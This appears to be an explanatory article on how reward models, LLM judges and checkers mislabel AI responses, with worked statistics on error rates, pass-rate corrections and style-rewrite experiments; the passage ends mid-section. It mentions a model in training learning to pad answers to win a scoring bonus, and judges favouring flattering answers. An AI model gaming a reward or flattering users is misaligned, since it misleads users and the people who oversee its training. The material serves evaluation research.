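# How reward models and automated graders mislabel the quality of AI responses

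## Automated preference labels and the two ways they go wrong

To build a chat model, developers first train a language model to predict text from a very large corpus, then adjust it with examples of the behaviour they want. Much of this later work uses preference data, in which each record holds a prompt, two responses and a label marking the better one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people supply the labels, developers fit a scoring model to them, and the language model learns to produce responses with high scores. A later method, direct preference optimization (DPO), leaves out the scoring model and trains the language model directly on the labelled pairs.

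Human labels are slow and expensive to collect, so developers increasingly replace or supplement them with labels from other models, as *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (Xia, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes. Any automated system that scores a response, or picks the better of two, is a labeler. Its output depends partly on the response's content and partly on features such as length or layout. When those features outweigh the content, a labeler can flag a good response, which wastes the time of whoever checks it, or pass a bad one, which then reaches users or the next model's training set.

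### One prompt through the pipeline

Suppose someone asks how long sunlight takes to reach Earth. Response A says only "About eight minutes." Response B thanks the user for a fascinating question, covers the Sun's core and the speed of light under three headings, and wrongly concludes that it takes eighteen minutes. A labeler scores A at 0.9 and B at 2.1, so the pipeline records B as the chosen response and A as the rejected one.

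The scores also go to a gate, a rule that turns a labeler's output into a decision. This gate passes every response that scores above 1.0 and sends the rest to a human reviewer. The reviewer reads A, finds nothing wrong and releases it. B goes into the training set unread. The reviewer saw A without B, so the label on the pair doesn't change, and training on it will push the next model to favor long wrong answers over short right ones.

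Many pipelines have no review queue. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes one such pipeline, used for a family of Japanese and English models. The developers sampled four responses per prompt and had another model score most of them from 1 to 10. They took the highest-scoring response as chosen and the lowest as rejected, and kept the pair only if the top score exceeded 6 and the gap was at least 2. Scores of 9, 8, 7 and 4 yield a training pair. Scores of 6, 5, 4 and 2 don't, because the top score is too low, and neither do 8, 8, 7 and 7, because the gap is too small. Anything that fails this filter is discarded without review, so flagging a good response loses a training example but takes no reviewer time.

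The same developers dropped any pair in which one final answer had more than one and a half times as many tokens (words or word fragments) as the other. This filter would have removed the sunlight pair, but it would also remove pairs in which the much longer answer was better. *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026), a report on a Cantonese model whose developers collected no human preference labels, instead describes a rule requiring the chosen response to have a longer final answer than the rejected one. Under that rule, no pair with A chosen over B could enter the training set, whatever their scores.

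### Reward models, LLM judges and checkers

A reward model is a language model retrained on labeled pairs of responses to output a single number for a response. An LLM judge is an ordinary language model prompted to grade a response or choose between two. A checker compares a response with a reference answer or, for code, runs it against tests. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) treat all three as "proxy rewards" because each stands in for a true reward that nobody can observe directly.

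A checker may be a language model, as a judge is, but it differs from a judge in having a reference answer. *CompassVerifier* (2025) distinguishes subjective judgment, which has no correct answer to go by and covers matters such as usefulness and creativity, from objective judgment, which only has to establish whether a response agrees with the known answer. In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) further divide checkers into programs that extract and compare a final answer, programs that execute the response, and models that read the response beside the reference. Checkers can still make mistakes. If the reference for the sunlight question is "499 seconds", a program that compares strings will reject the correct answer "About eight minutes".

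Researchers do not use these names consistently. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies "LLM-judge" to both reward models and prompted judges, and *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) calls both "preference models". The distinction is still useful because the two mechanisms allow different errors. A standard reward model scores each response separately, so the order of the two cannot affect the result. When a judge reads both responses in one prompt, their order can affect its verdict. For this reason, *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (2026), which compares websites, runs its LLM judge twice on every pair with the sides swapped.

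A reward model trained on an LLM judge's labels can also inherit the judge's errors. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes how the developers of the open OLMo 2 models had an LLM judge rate responses for helpfulness, truthfulness, honesty and instruction-following. They used the response with the highest average rating as the chosen one and drew the rejected one from the rest. They then trained reward models on pairs of this kind, and in a final stage trained the language models on prompts with checkable answers.

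### From scores to probabilities

Most reward models rest on a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It turns the difference between two scores into the probability that response A beats response B:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(r(A) - r(B)\big) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

Here $r$ is the score and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1 and passes through 0.5 when the scores are equal. For the sunlight pair, B's score is higher by 2.1 − 0.9 = 1.2, and σ(1.2) is about 0.77, so the reward model assigns a probability of about 77% to B being the better response.

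The probability depends only on the difference between the two scores. Adding ten to both scores leaves it at 0.77, so a score has no natural zero and no particular value marks a response as acceptable. Someone has to choose the gate's threshold of 1.0 in the example, ideally by comparing scores with responses that people have read.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on the method, explains that training uses the same difference. For each pair, the developers minimise the loss −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), which is small when the chosen response already has the higher score. If a person labels A as chosen in the sunlight pair, the loss is 1.46, and training raises A's score and lowers B's. If the label names B instead, the loss is only 0.26 and the scores change much less. When the model already ranks a pair correctly with 77% confidence, a wrong label therefore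 moves the scores in the wrong direction, and by about three times as much as a correct label would move them (the slopes of the loss are 0.77 and 0.23).

The probability can also be used to filter existing labels. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, cleaned a large collection of public preference pairs by computing, for each, the probability that the recorded winner was the better response. In one of their filters, pairs above 0.5 kept their label with no further check, and the rest went to a group of LLM judges whose prompts included similar pairs with human labels. If a public dataset listed B as the winner, a reward model with the scores above would give that label a probability of 0.77, and the pair would keep it. This kind of filter cannot catch an error that the reward model shares with the original label. Liu and colleagues added a separate filter that uses a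 reward model trained only on pairs verified by people.

### False alarms and misses

The terms for a gate's errors come from signal detection theory. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) summarizes the theory as a model of an observer who reports a signal whenever the evidence exceeds a threshold. For a gate, the signal is a bad response, and the gate fires when it flags a response for rejection or human review. A gate over-fires when it flags a response that human review would accept, and this error is called a false alarm. It under-fires when it passes a response that human review would reject, which is called a miss. In the example, A was a false alarm and B was a miss.

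The theory separates how well a labeler tells good from bad and how readily the gate fires. Write $H$ for the share of bad responses that the gate flags, $F$ for the share of good responses that it flags, and $z$ for the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. Then

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\big(z(H) + z(F)\big)$$

where the sensitivity $d'$ measures the separation and the criterion $c$ the position of the threshold. Take a gate that flags 80% of bad responses and 20% of good ones, so that $d'$ is 1.68 and $c$ is 0. Its owner wants to catch 90% of the bad ones and raises the passing score. With the same labeler, and on the theory's assumption that the evidence follows two bell curves of equal width, the gate will now flag 34% of the good responses. Moving the threshold exchanges misses for false alarms; only a labeler with a higher $d'$ can reduce both. (How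 many of the flagged responses are in fact bad depends also on the base rate, the share of bad responses before the gate.)

All of this treats the bad response as the signal, but researchers who study checkers usually treat acceptance as the positive class, since an accepted response earns the reward. Gupta and Joshi do this, as do Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, so their "false positive" is a wrong response that the checker accepted. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) uses the plainer terms "false-accept rate" and "false-reject rate", which it counts over single items on a marking checklist.

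Even the term "false alarm" has opposite meanings in different papers. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which studies language models that oversee the recommendations of other systems, uses it to mean rejecting correct work. *GeoContext* (2026), which studies models that check claims about where a photograph was taken, uses it to mean confirming a false claim. A negative $c$ therefore indicates an overseer that is too quick to reject in *Beyond Accuracy*, but a model that is too quick to confirm in *GeoContext*.

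| Source | Its term | What happened | Equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gupta and Joshi; Cai and colleagues | false positive | checker accepted a wrong response | miss |
| Gupta and Joshi; Cai and colleagues | false negative | checker rejected a correct response | false alarm |
| *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* | false accept | judge marked an absent element as present | miss |
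| *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* | false reject | judge marked a present element as absent | false alarm |
| *GeoContext* | false alarm | model confirmed a false claim | miss |
| *Beyond Accuracy* | false alarm | overseer rejected correct work | false alarm |

From here on, a "miss" is a bad response that the labeler passed, and a "false alarm" is a good response that it flagged or rejected, even if the original study used different terms.

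### Reversed labels

A preference pair does not fit this scheme, because choosing one response over another does not show whether either is good enough. Both may be excellent, or both useless. The only possible error is a reversed label, which favors the response that people judge worse. Xia and colleagues write $Z$ for the human label on a pair, which is 1 if the person prefers the first response and 0 otherwise, and $\widehat{Z}$ for the AI label on the same pair. The AI evaluator is biased wherever its probability of preferring the first response differs from a person's.

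When a labeler wrongly chooses B over A, it overrates B and underrates A by the same amount. To call this a bias, we have to name the feature that the labeler favors or penalizes. The sunlight pair can't identify that feature because B is longer, has headings, flatters the user and may have come second in the prompt, and any of these could have affected the label. Bharadwaj and colleagues therefore build pairs in which a rewrite amplifies one feature and, as far as possible, leaves the rest alone. They then compute the skew rate, which is the share of pairs in which the labeler picks the rewritten response, and the miscalibration rate, which is the share of reversed labels, where the labeler's pick differs from the human majority's.

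Two labelers can have the same error rate but different biases towards padding. Given a hundred pairs, each with a plain and a padded version of one answer, people might choose the padded version 50 times and a labeler might choose it 70 times. If the labeler reverses 30 of people's choices, 25 of those reversals must favour the padded version and 5 the plain one. A second labeler that reversed 15 choices in each direction would be equally inaccurate but have no bias towards padding.

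### Quality, taste and artifacts

People who judge a response ask whether it is correct, addresses the question and is useful to the person who asked. Developers give LLM judges similar criteria. The judge prompt for LLM-jp-4, for example, listed usefulness, relevance, correctness, depth, creativity and specificity. A reader can assess some of these at a glance, but checking correctness often takes work. In the annotation protocol of Liu and colleagues, people had to check factual claims with a search engine and have code executed before they decided. The human verdict, from one person or several, is the human reference for scoring a labeler. It can also be wrong. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that an annotator may reward a confident tone in a wrong answer.

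An artifact is a label, or part of a score, caused by a feature that has no bearing on quality. Clear examples of such features are a trailing full stop and the response's position in the judge's prompt. Length is harder to classify because extra words sometimes add information, so whether its effect is an artifact depends on what the extra words contribute to that particular answer.

Artifacts also differ from noise because they are systematic errors. Gupta and Joshi call an error systematic if it depends on some property of the response, such as its format, and random if, once we know whether the response is correct, nothing else about the prompt or the response helps predict the error. Random errors tend to cancel out over many labels, but a bonus for padding recurs on every padded response, and a language model in training can learn to pad its responses to get it.

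Readers' tastes differ, so one may prefer a numbered list and another prose without either being wrong. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) treats each annotator as having their own implicit reward function, to which developers fit a single score. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) argues that this score is not a neutral average of what people want, because it depends on whose comparisons the developers sampled and how they combined them. A labeler that disagrees with one reader about lists is therefore not necessarily wrong. Bharadwaj and colleagues handle this by using the human preference rate as the baseline. If people pick the list in 60% of pairs, a labeler should pick it in about 60%, and one that picks it in 90% favors lists more than the human baseline supports.

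B wrongly gives the figure as eighteen minutes, so it is a bad response by any standard and can only have ranked higher because of features irrelevant to its quality. If B gave the correct figure of eight minutes, the better response would depend on the user. A pupil writing an essay might well want B, while someone in the middle of a pub quiz would want A.

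## What error rates imply for review queues and accepted outputs

If 5% of 10,000 responses are bad, a gate that flags 90% of bad responses and 10% of good ones will flag 450 of the 500 bad responses and 950 of the 9,500 good ones. Reviewers will receive 1,400 responses, of which about 32% are bad (the precision of the flags). The gate will pass the other 8,600 responses, including 50 bad ones.

With a base rate of 30% and the same gate, the queue grows to 3,400 items, of which 2,700 are bad. Precision rises to 79%, although the labeler is no better at telling good from bad. The number of bad items it misses also rises, from 50 to 300.

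The link between precision and base rate is simplest in terms of odds. If $b$ is the base rate, and $H$ and $F$ are again the shares of bad and good responses that the gate flags, then

$$\frac{\text{precision}}{1-\text{precision}} = \frac{H}{F}\times\frac{b}{1-b}$$

Here $H/F$ is 9, so a flag multiplies the odds that a response is bad by nine. At a base rate of 5%, a flag raises those odds from 1 to 19 to 9 to 19. Half of the flags are correct at a base rate of 10%, and about one in twelve at 1%. When developers improve the model that writes the responses, they lower the base rate, so reviewers will see more false alarms per bad response even if the labeler hasn't changed.

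Overall accuracy does not reflect any of this, because the labeler judges 90% of responses correctly at any base rate. If 5% of responses are bad, a gate that passed everything would be right 95% of the time but catch none of the bad ones.

### Moving the threshold

The gate's owner can shorten the queue by lowering the score that a response needs to pass. The table shows the effect at a base rate of 5%, again assuming bell curves of equal width. Every row uses the same labeler, with a $d'$ of 2.56.

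| Bad responses caught | Good responses flagged | Items in queue | False alarms | Precision | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 41% | 4,356 | 3,861 | 11% | 5 |
| 95% | 18% | 2,178 | 1,703 | 22% | 25 |
| 90% | 10% | 1,400 | 950 | 32% | 50 |
| 82% | 5% | 885 | 475 | 46% | 90 |
| 59% | 1% | 392 | 95 | 76% | 203 |

Each additional bad response takes more review time to catch than the last. Raising the share of bad responses caught from 90% to 95% catches 25 more and adds 753 false alarms, or about 30 per extra catch. Going from 95% to 99% adds 108 per extra catch. If a reviewer spends five minutes on each item, the time needed for one more catch rises from two and a half hours to nine. That may be worthwhile for medical advice but not for restaurant tips. These figures assume that scores follow bell curves, which real scores may not, so actual review times may differ.

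### Why the pass rate misstates quality

Developers often report the share of responses that an LLM judge accepts as if it were the share that are good. In the example, the gate passes 86% of responses when 95% are good, and 66% when 70% are good. If only 20% were good, it would pass 26%. The pass rate therefore understates the quality of a strong model and overstates that of a weak one. It also shrinks the difference between models, so a gain of 25 points, from 70% to 95%, appears as a gain of 20.

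Anyone who knows the labeler's error rates can undo the distortion. The usual formula counts a good response as the positive case. Sensitivity ($Se$) then means the share of good responses that the labeler passes, which is $1-F$ and not the $d'$ of signal detection theory. Specificity ($Sp$) means the share of bad responses that it flags, which is $H$. Both are 0.9 here. If $g$ is the true share of good responses, the expected pass rate $p$ is made up of good responses that pass and bad ones that slip through:

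$$p = Se\cdot g + (1-Sp)(1-g)$$

Solving for $g$ gives

$$g = \frac{p + Sp - 1}{Se + Sp - 1}$$

With a pass rate of 0.86, the corrected estimate is (0.86 + 0.9 − 1) / 0.8 = 0.95, and with 0.66 it is 0.70. Both match the true share of good responses. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the correction in 1978 for medical screening tests, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies it to language models. The paper shows that the pass rate equals the true share of good responses only when that share is $g = (1-Sp)/(2-Se-Sp)$, where $Se$ is sensitivity and $Sp$ is specificity. For the labeler here that is 50%. A more lenient judge, with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, overstates the share of good responses for every model whose true share is below 75%.

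The denominator, $Se + Sp - 1$, is called Youden's J. It equals 0.8 here, so an error of one point in the pass rate becomes an error of 1.25 points in the corrected figure. If J were 0.2, it would become five points. When J is zero, the labeler passes good and bad responses at the same rate, and no correction is possible.

### Calibration sets and confidence intervals

Nobody knows a labeler's error rates in advance. Lee and colleagues estimate them from a calibration set, a collection of responses that have both a human verdict and the labeler's. The corrected figure is then uncertain for two reasons, because the judged responses are a sample and because the calibration set is another. Its variance is approximately

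$$\frac{1}{J^2}\left[\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + (1-g)^2\,\frac{Sp(1-Sp)}{m_{\text{bad}}} + g^2\,\frac{Se(1-Se)}{m_{\text{good}}}\right]$$

where $n$ is the number of responses with only the labeler's verdict, and $m_{\text{bad}}$ and $m_{\text{good}}$ are the numbers of bad and good responses in the calibration set. For the example at a base rate of 5%, a calibration set of 100 good and 100 bad responses gives a 95% interval of about ±7 points around the corrected figure of 95%. Running the labeler on more responses would hardly narrow it, since that affects only the first term, which is less than 2% of the total. Lee and colleagues also derive a rule for dividing the human labels. In this case it recommends about 172 good responses and 28 bad ones, which narrows the interval to ±5.4 points.

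In a simulation with 1,000 judged responses and 200 calibration labels, intervals around the raw pass rate almost never contained the true value, whereas the method's corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time. A second test used votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from two anonymous models, as the truth for six models' win rates, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge. The correction reduced the bias for all six, but the intervals were 18 to 27 points wide, too wide to separate models of similar quality.

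The human labels might give a more precise estimate without the automated labeler. If people read 200 of the 10,000 responses at random, they get an interval of about ±3 points, narrower than either corrected interval. At a base rate of 30%, the labeler does help. The interval is ±6.4 points with 200 random human labels alone and ±5.3 when those labels are used to calibrate the labeler. Lee and colleagues work out when calibration beats direct reading. For a labeler with sensitivity and specificity of 0.9, between 17% and 83% of the responses must be good. None of the seven judges they tried on Chatbot Arena met the general condition, though GPT-4.1-mini met it on AlpacaEval, which they describe as easier.

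*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with newer models. Eight models judged one another's answers to MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with a known key, giving 56 pairings of a judge with a model being judged. Calibrating the judge would have taken fewer human labels than checking answers directly in only six pairings, and in none on MMMU-Pro, a similar test with images. Claude Sonnet 5 judged 84% of GPT-5.5's answers correctly, but about 81% of those answers were right, so a judge that accepted every answer would have done nearly as well. Calibrating Claude would have taken four times as many human labels as direct checking.

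Even this comparison favors the judge, because Choi and colleagues leave out the work of finding bad responses to calibrate on. If 5% of responses are bad, a developer must read about 560 random responses to find 28 bad ones. Taking them from the review queue instead would not work, because the labeler has already labeled every bad response there as bad, so its measured specificity would be 100%.

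Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) address the shortage of human labels in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*. They estimate the labeler's error rates and the share of bad responses together, and use the human labels to limit each error rate to an interval. If a labeler caught 9 of 10 bad calibration responses, their default bounds would keep the estimated catch rate between about 71% and 94%. Bounds that exclude the true rate bias the result, but Shen and colleagues accept some bias in exchange for lower variance. Their estimates had up to about 9% lower mean squared error than the alternatives they compared, and the gains were largest where human labels were scarcest.

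Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, consider a developer who only has to show that the share of bad responses is below some limit. They convert the limit into a flag rate. If 10% of responses were bad, the gate in the example would flag 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.10 = 18% of all responses, and it actually flags 14%. But if the error rates are estimated from 200 random responses, in which the labeler caught 9 of 10 bad ones and flagged 19 of 190 good ones, their formula lowers the threshold to 14.4% to keep the risk of wrongly certifying a model at 5%. The model then only just passes. With exact error rates, the threshold would be 17.4%. In the comparison that Feng and colleagues illustrate, every practical method does worse than a test with exact error rates.

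### When the calibration data differ from the new data

The Rogan–Gladen correction still holds if the share of good responses differs between the calibration set and the new data, as long as the labeler passes good and bad responses at the same rates as before. Some other methods do not hold under this change. Prediction-powered inference, in its simplest form, measures the average gap between human and automated verdicts on the calibration set and adds it to the new pass rate. In the example, if 70% of the calibration responses are good and the labeler passes 66%, the gap is 4 points. On new data with a pass rate of 86%, this method estimates that 90% of responses are good, while the Rogan–Gladen formula gives the true 95%.

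*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) nevertheless recommends prediction-powered methods. In its simulations, they were less biased in small samples than the Rogan–Gladen formula and gave more efficient intervals, and it proves that their variance is lower in large samples. The two results are compatible. A developer who can draw the calibration set at random from the responses under evaluation should prefer prediction-powered methods, while one who has to reuse an old calibration set needs the Rogan–Gladen formula, which remains valid when the base rate changes.

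Neither approach works if the labeler's error rates change. Suppose model A produces 85% good responses and the labeler behaves as before, so 78% pass. Model B produces only 80% good responses, but its bad ones are long and sound confident, and the labeler catches only 70% of them. B's pass rate is also 78% (0.9 × 0.80 + 0.3 × 0.20). The formula therefore estimates that 85% of each model's responses are good, although B produces a third more bad responses than A.

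*When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) analyzes this problem for comparisons between two versions of a system. If the judge is equally accurate on both, its errors only shrink the measured difference by a known factor. If its accuracy differs between them, rescaling can't remove the errors, and the developer needs human labels from both versions to estimate or bound the distortion. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), the reliability of corrected scores likewise depends on both the size of J and how much it varies between models.

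Artifacts are a reason to doubt that stability, because a labeler that favors length will have a higher miss rate on a wordy model than on a terse one. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that length and style may break their assumption, and suggest calibrating separately on short and long responses. Shen and colleagues similarly split responses by the judge's confidence and estimate error rates within each group, which gave up to about 30% lower mean squared error than the best alternative. However, splitting leaves fewer human labels in each group, and a developer can only split by features that somebody has thought of.

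### Selecting outputs through a gate

Many pipelines use rejection sampling, which means sampling new attempts at a prompt until one passes the gate. Suppose the prompt is hard and only 5% of the model's attempts are good. Of 10,000 attempts, the gate from the example would pass 450 of the 500 good ones and 950 of the 9,500 bad ones, so 68% of the attempts that pass would be bad.

An accepted answer has a 68% chance of being bad however many attempts came before it, because every attempt faces the same odds. Resampling only raises the chance that some answer passes, from 14% after one attempt to 78% after ten and 95% after twenty.

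When prompts vary in difficulty, resampling until an answer is accepted raises the share of bad answers in the accepted pool. For example, a set might contain 900 easy prompts, on which 95% of attempts are good, and 100 hard prompts, on which 5% are. After one attempt at each, the gate passes about 788 answers, of which 14 (1.8%) are bad. If the model retries until every prompt has an accepted answer, 73 of the 1,000 accepted answers (7.3%) are bad. Most easy prompts pass on the first attempt, so the answers accepted later come disproportionately from hard prompts.

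Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found this pattern in code. They accepted programs that passed the standard tests of two programming benchmarks, then checked correctness with much larger test suites. Weaker models had a higher share of wrong programs among those accepted, and some could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited resampling. The paper also assigned a value of 1 to each accepted correct program and a penalty between 0 and 8 to each accepted wrong one. The best number of attempts was often below ten, and it could be zero when the penalty exceeded 1. On the hard prompt above, accepting answers is worthwhile only if the penalty for a bad one is less than 0.47 times the value of a good one. For mathematics, *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) found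 that the gap between automatic and manual accuracy persisted as the number of samples grew, and that harder benchmarks had more misses.

Which error rate matters more depends on how the labels are used. Removing every false alarm would lower the bad share of accepted answers on the hard prompt only from 68% to 66%, because a false alarm mainly makes the model try again. Cutting the miss rate from 10% to 1% would lower that share to 17%. False alarms matter more in the review queue at a base rate of 5%. Catching every bad response would raise precision from 32% to 34%, while cutting the false-alarm rate to 1% would raise it to 83%. A developer who uses one labeler for both purposes may need a different threshold for each.

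The 68% also depends on the assumption that the gate passes a tenth of the bad attempts at this particular hard prompt. A miss rate of 10% could instead be an average over many hard prompts, with the gate passing no bad attempts on 90% of them and every bad attempt on the rest. With one attempt at each prompt, 68% of the accepted answers would still be bad. With unlimited resampling, though, the first group would eventually yield only good answers, and the bad share would fall to about 10%. Resampling can therefore help a great deal when misses are concentrated on a few prompts, though it doesn't help on those prompts.

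For this reason Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, define error rates for one prompt at a time. Their theory, which they presented at the ICLR 2026 conference, also covers what happens when the developer raises the passing score. At each threshold the gate accepts some share $T$ of good attempts and some share $A$ of bad ones, and the curve of $T$ against $A$ is the labeler's ROC curve. If $\pi$ is the share of attempts that are good, the accuracy of accepted answers and the average number of attempts for each are

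$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{T\pi}{T\pi + A(1-\pi)}, \qquad \text{attempts} = \frac{1}{T\pi + A(1-\pi)}$$

On the hard prompt, the original gate reaches 32% accuracy after about seven attempts. Under the bell curves in the earlier table, a gate strict enough to accept only 1% of bad attempts would accept 59% of good ones, which would raise accuracy to 76% but take about 26 attempts. An even stricter gate would be more accurate but require more attempts.

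That progress stops if some bad answers score as high as the best good ones. Suppose the labeler gives its top mark to 30% of good attempts and 1% of bad ones. No threshold can separate attempts with the same mark, so the accuracy of accepted answers can't exceed 61%, and reaching that level takes about 41 attempts per accepted answer. For continuous scores, Dorner and colleagues prove that the ceiling depends on the slope of the ROC curve at its strict end, where the gate accepts almost nothing. A bad answer that reaches the top of the scale through padding or a confident tone therefore limits accuracy more than one that barely passes. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) extends the theory to include the generator's coverage. Coverage limits every selection method, because a labeler can't pick a good answer that the model never produces.

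The same ceiling applies to best-of-N sampling, in which the developer draws a fixed number of attempts and keeps the one with the highest score. Dorner and colleagues show that rejection sampling does at least as well for the same average number of attempts if the ROC curve is concave, as it usually is, and that the two methods converge as the number of attempts grows. They also prove that a trial with few attempts can't reveal the ceiling, because accuracy then depends on the lenient end of the curve. In their experiments, a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, answered school math problems from the GSM8K benchmark, and larger models scored its answers. With few attempts, a labeler with 4 billion parameters selected answers as well as one with 32 billion, and a difference appeared only with more attempts.

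## Experiments that change the style of a response and keep its content

When two responses differ in several ways, as in the sunlight pair, researchers can't tell from the label which feature the labeler favored. Large collections of ordinary responses have the same problem. If the longer answers in a dataset tend to be more accurate, a reward model that responds only to accuracy will still give them higher scores on average, and a researcher who compares those averages will conclude that it favors length. To isolate one feature, researchers have a language model rewrite a response so that only that feature changes, and check whether the label changes too.

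### Rewriting twice

A model asked to rewrite a response rarely changes only what it was told to change. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) showed this in *RATE* with film reviews. They added typos to reviews that began with a vowel and scored all the reviews with a reward model. One of the misspelled reviews scored −7.6. GPT-4o then rewrote it to begin with a consonant and also corrected the spelling, without being told to. The new version scored −5.6. Comparing the two scores would suggest that opening with a vowel lowers the score by two points, even though the spelling had also changed.

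Their solution is to rewrite the rewrite. GPT-4o changed the review back so that it began with a vowel again, and this third version also scored −5.6. Both rewritten versions have clean spelling, so the difference between them gives the right answer, which is that the opening letter has no effect. If $y^{+}$ is the version with more of a feature, $y^{0}$ is the version that results from rewriting $y^{+}$ to undo it, and $r$ is the score, then the effect of the feature on one response is

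$$\Delta = r(y^{+}) - r(y^{0})$$

The comparison excludes the original response. The rewriter's side effects cancel on average under two assumptions. First, the side effects must not depend on the direction of the rewrite. This assumption would fail if GPT-4o polished the grammar more when adding jargon than when removing it. Second, their effect on the score must add to the feature's effect without interacting with it.

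As Reber and colleagues added more typos, the effect estimated by the double rewrite stayed near zero, while the estimates from the single rewrite and the plain comparison of averages moved further from zero. When they applied the double rewrite to several leading reward models, it gave much smaller effects for length than the plain comparison did. They suggest that much of the reported "length bias" may come from how researchers measured it. Their method doesn't involve people, however, so it can't show whether the remaining effect is larger or smaller than people's preference for length.

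### Skew and miscalibration

Bharadwaj and colleagues added human votes to this design, which gave them the skew and miscalibration rates introduced earlier. In symbols, with $N$ pairs, let $a_i$ be 1 if the labeler picks the version with more of the feature in pair $i$, and 0 otherwise, and let $b_i$ record the majority choice of the people in the same way. The skew rate $s$, the human skew rate $h$ and the miscalibration rate $m$ are then

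$$s = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i a_i, \qquad h = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i b_i, \qquad m = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i |a_i - b_i|$$

Miscalibration includes disagreements between the labeler and people in both directions, so it can't be smaller than the gap between their skew rates. If a labeler picks the amplified version in 60 of 100 pairs and people pick it in 35, they disagree on at least 25 pairs.

If the labeler's choices had nothing to do with people's, their expected rate of disagreement would be $s(1-h) + h(1-s)$, or 53% in this example. A labeler that disagrees with people that often has learned nothing about in which of these pairs people would prefer the amplified version.

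### Five features and seven labelers

Bharadwaj and colleagues studied length, list structure, jargon, vagueness and sycophancy (agreeing with the user or validating their views), using 100 questions for each. The questions for length, structure and jargon came from Chatbot Arena. The sycophancy questions expressed an opinion, such as that modern art is lazy, and the vagueness questions asked about research on language processing, where readers need specifics. GPT-4o wrote the answers and both rewrites.

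Four reward models, all trained on an early version of the public Skywork preference dataset, scored the pairs. Three LLM judges (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) also chose between the two versions. Three people voted on each pair, and their majority vote served as the human reference.

Averaged over the five features, the reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs. Disagreement exceeded 50% for vagueness and jargon but was only about 15% for list structure. For jargon, the reward models picked the more technical version 47.5% of the time, while people picked it 20.9% of the time. Independent choices made at those rates would disagree on about 49% of pairs, so the reward models' choices were almost unrelated to people's. If the disagreement were exactly 50%, the reward models would have chosen jargon when people preferred plain language in about 38 of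 every 100 pairs, and plain language when people preferred jargon in about 12.

The reward models picked the longer version in 60.1% of pairs, while people picked it in only 33.7%. The small length effects that Reber and colleagues found are therefore compatible with a substantial bias, since readers may dislike the padding.

The LLM judges erred most on length and vagueness. They also chose the sycophantic version in roughly 75–85% of pairs, compared with about 50% for people. The reward models chose it slightly less often than people did, so a developer who replaced one of them with one of these judges would have introduced a bias towards flattery. All three judges date from early 2025 or before, so the size of the effect may differ for current judges.

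The human votes also call for some caution. People recruited online voted on four of the features in sessions of three to four minutes, which left little time to check facts. The researchers voted on vagueness themselves, knowing what they were testing. Bharadwaj and colleagues also report an agreement rate that counts a unanimous vote as 1 and a two-to-one vote as two thirds, so three people voting at random would average 75%. Agreement was 86% for vagueness and 81% for structure, but 74% for sycophancy and 72% for length.

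For length and sycophancy, the majority vote on any single pair may be little better than chance, and some of the measured miscalibration comes from the voters. The reward models' rate for sycophancy was 40.6%. The skew rates are more trustworthy because random votes average out over 100 pairs, though a rate near 50% still has a margin of error of about ten points. The gaps of 26 points for length and 27 for jargon are well above that.

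### People like lists too

List structure has the highest skew of the five features, but the reward models also come closest to people on it. They picked the more structured version in 89.5% of pairs, and people picked it about as often. By the human standard, this preference needed no correction, although someone who looked only at the labelers would have ranked it first among the biases to remove.

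That low disagreement is also weaker evidence of the reward models' judgment than it seems. If two parties each pick the structured version 89.5% of the time, and their choices are otherwise unrelated, they will disagree on 19% of pairs, which is not much more than the observed 15%. The reward models' choices match people's usual preference for structure, but these data give little evidence that the models can recognize the exceptions, such as an argument that a list would break up.

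The result also applies only to these questions and voters. The questions were single English sentences, and the answers could usually be divided into points. In a conversation about grief, people might prefer prose, and a reward model that still scored the list higher nine times out of ten would then be badly wrong.

### Rewrites that change the content

A more serious objection is that a rewriter can't always change an answer's style without changing its content. In one example from Bharadwaj and colleagues, the short answer lists three benefits of exercise. The longer version adds that the exercise should last at least thirty minutes a day and mentions the stress hormone cortisol. A reader might value these new claims.

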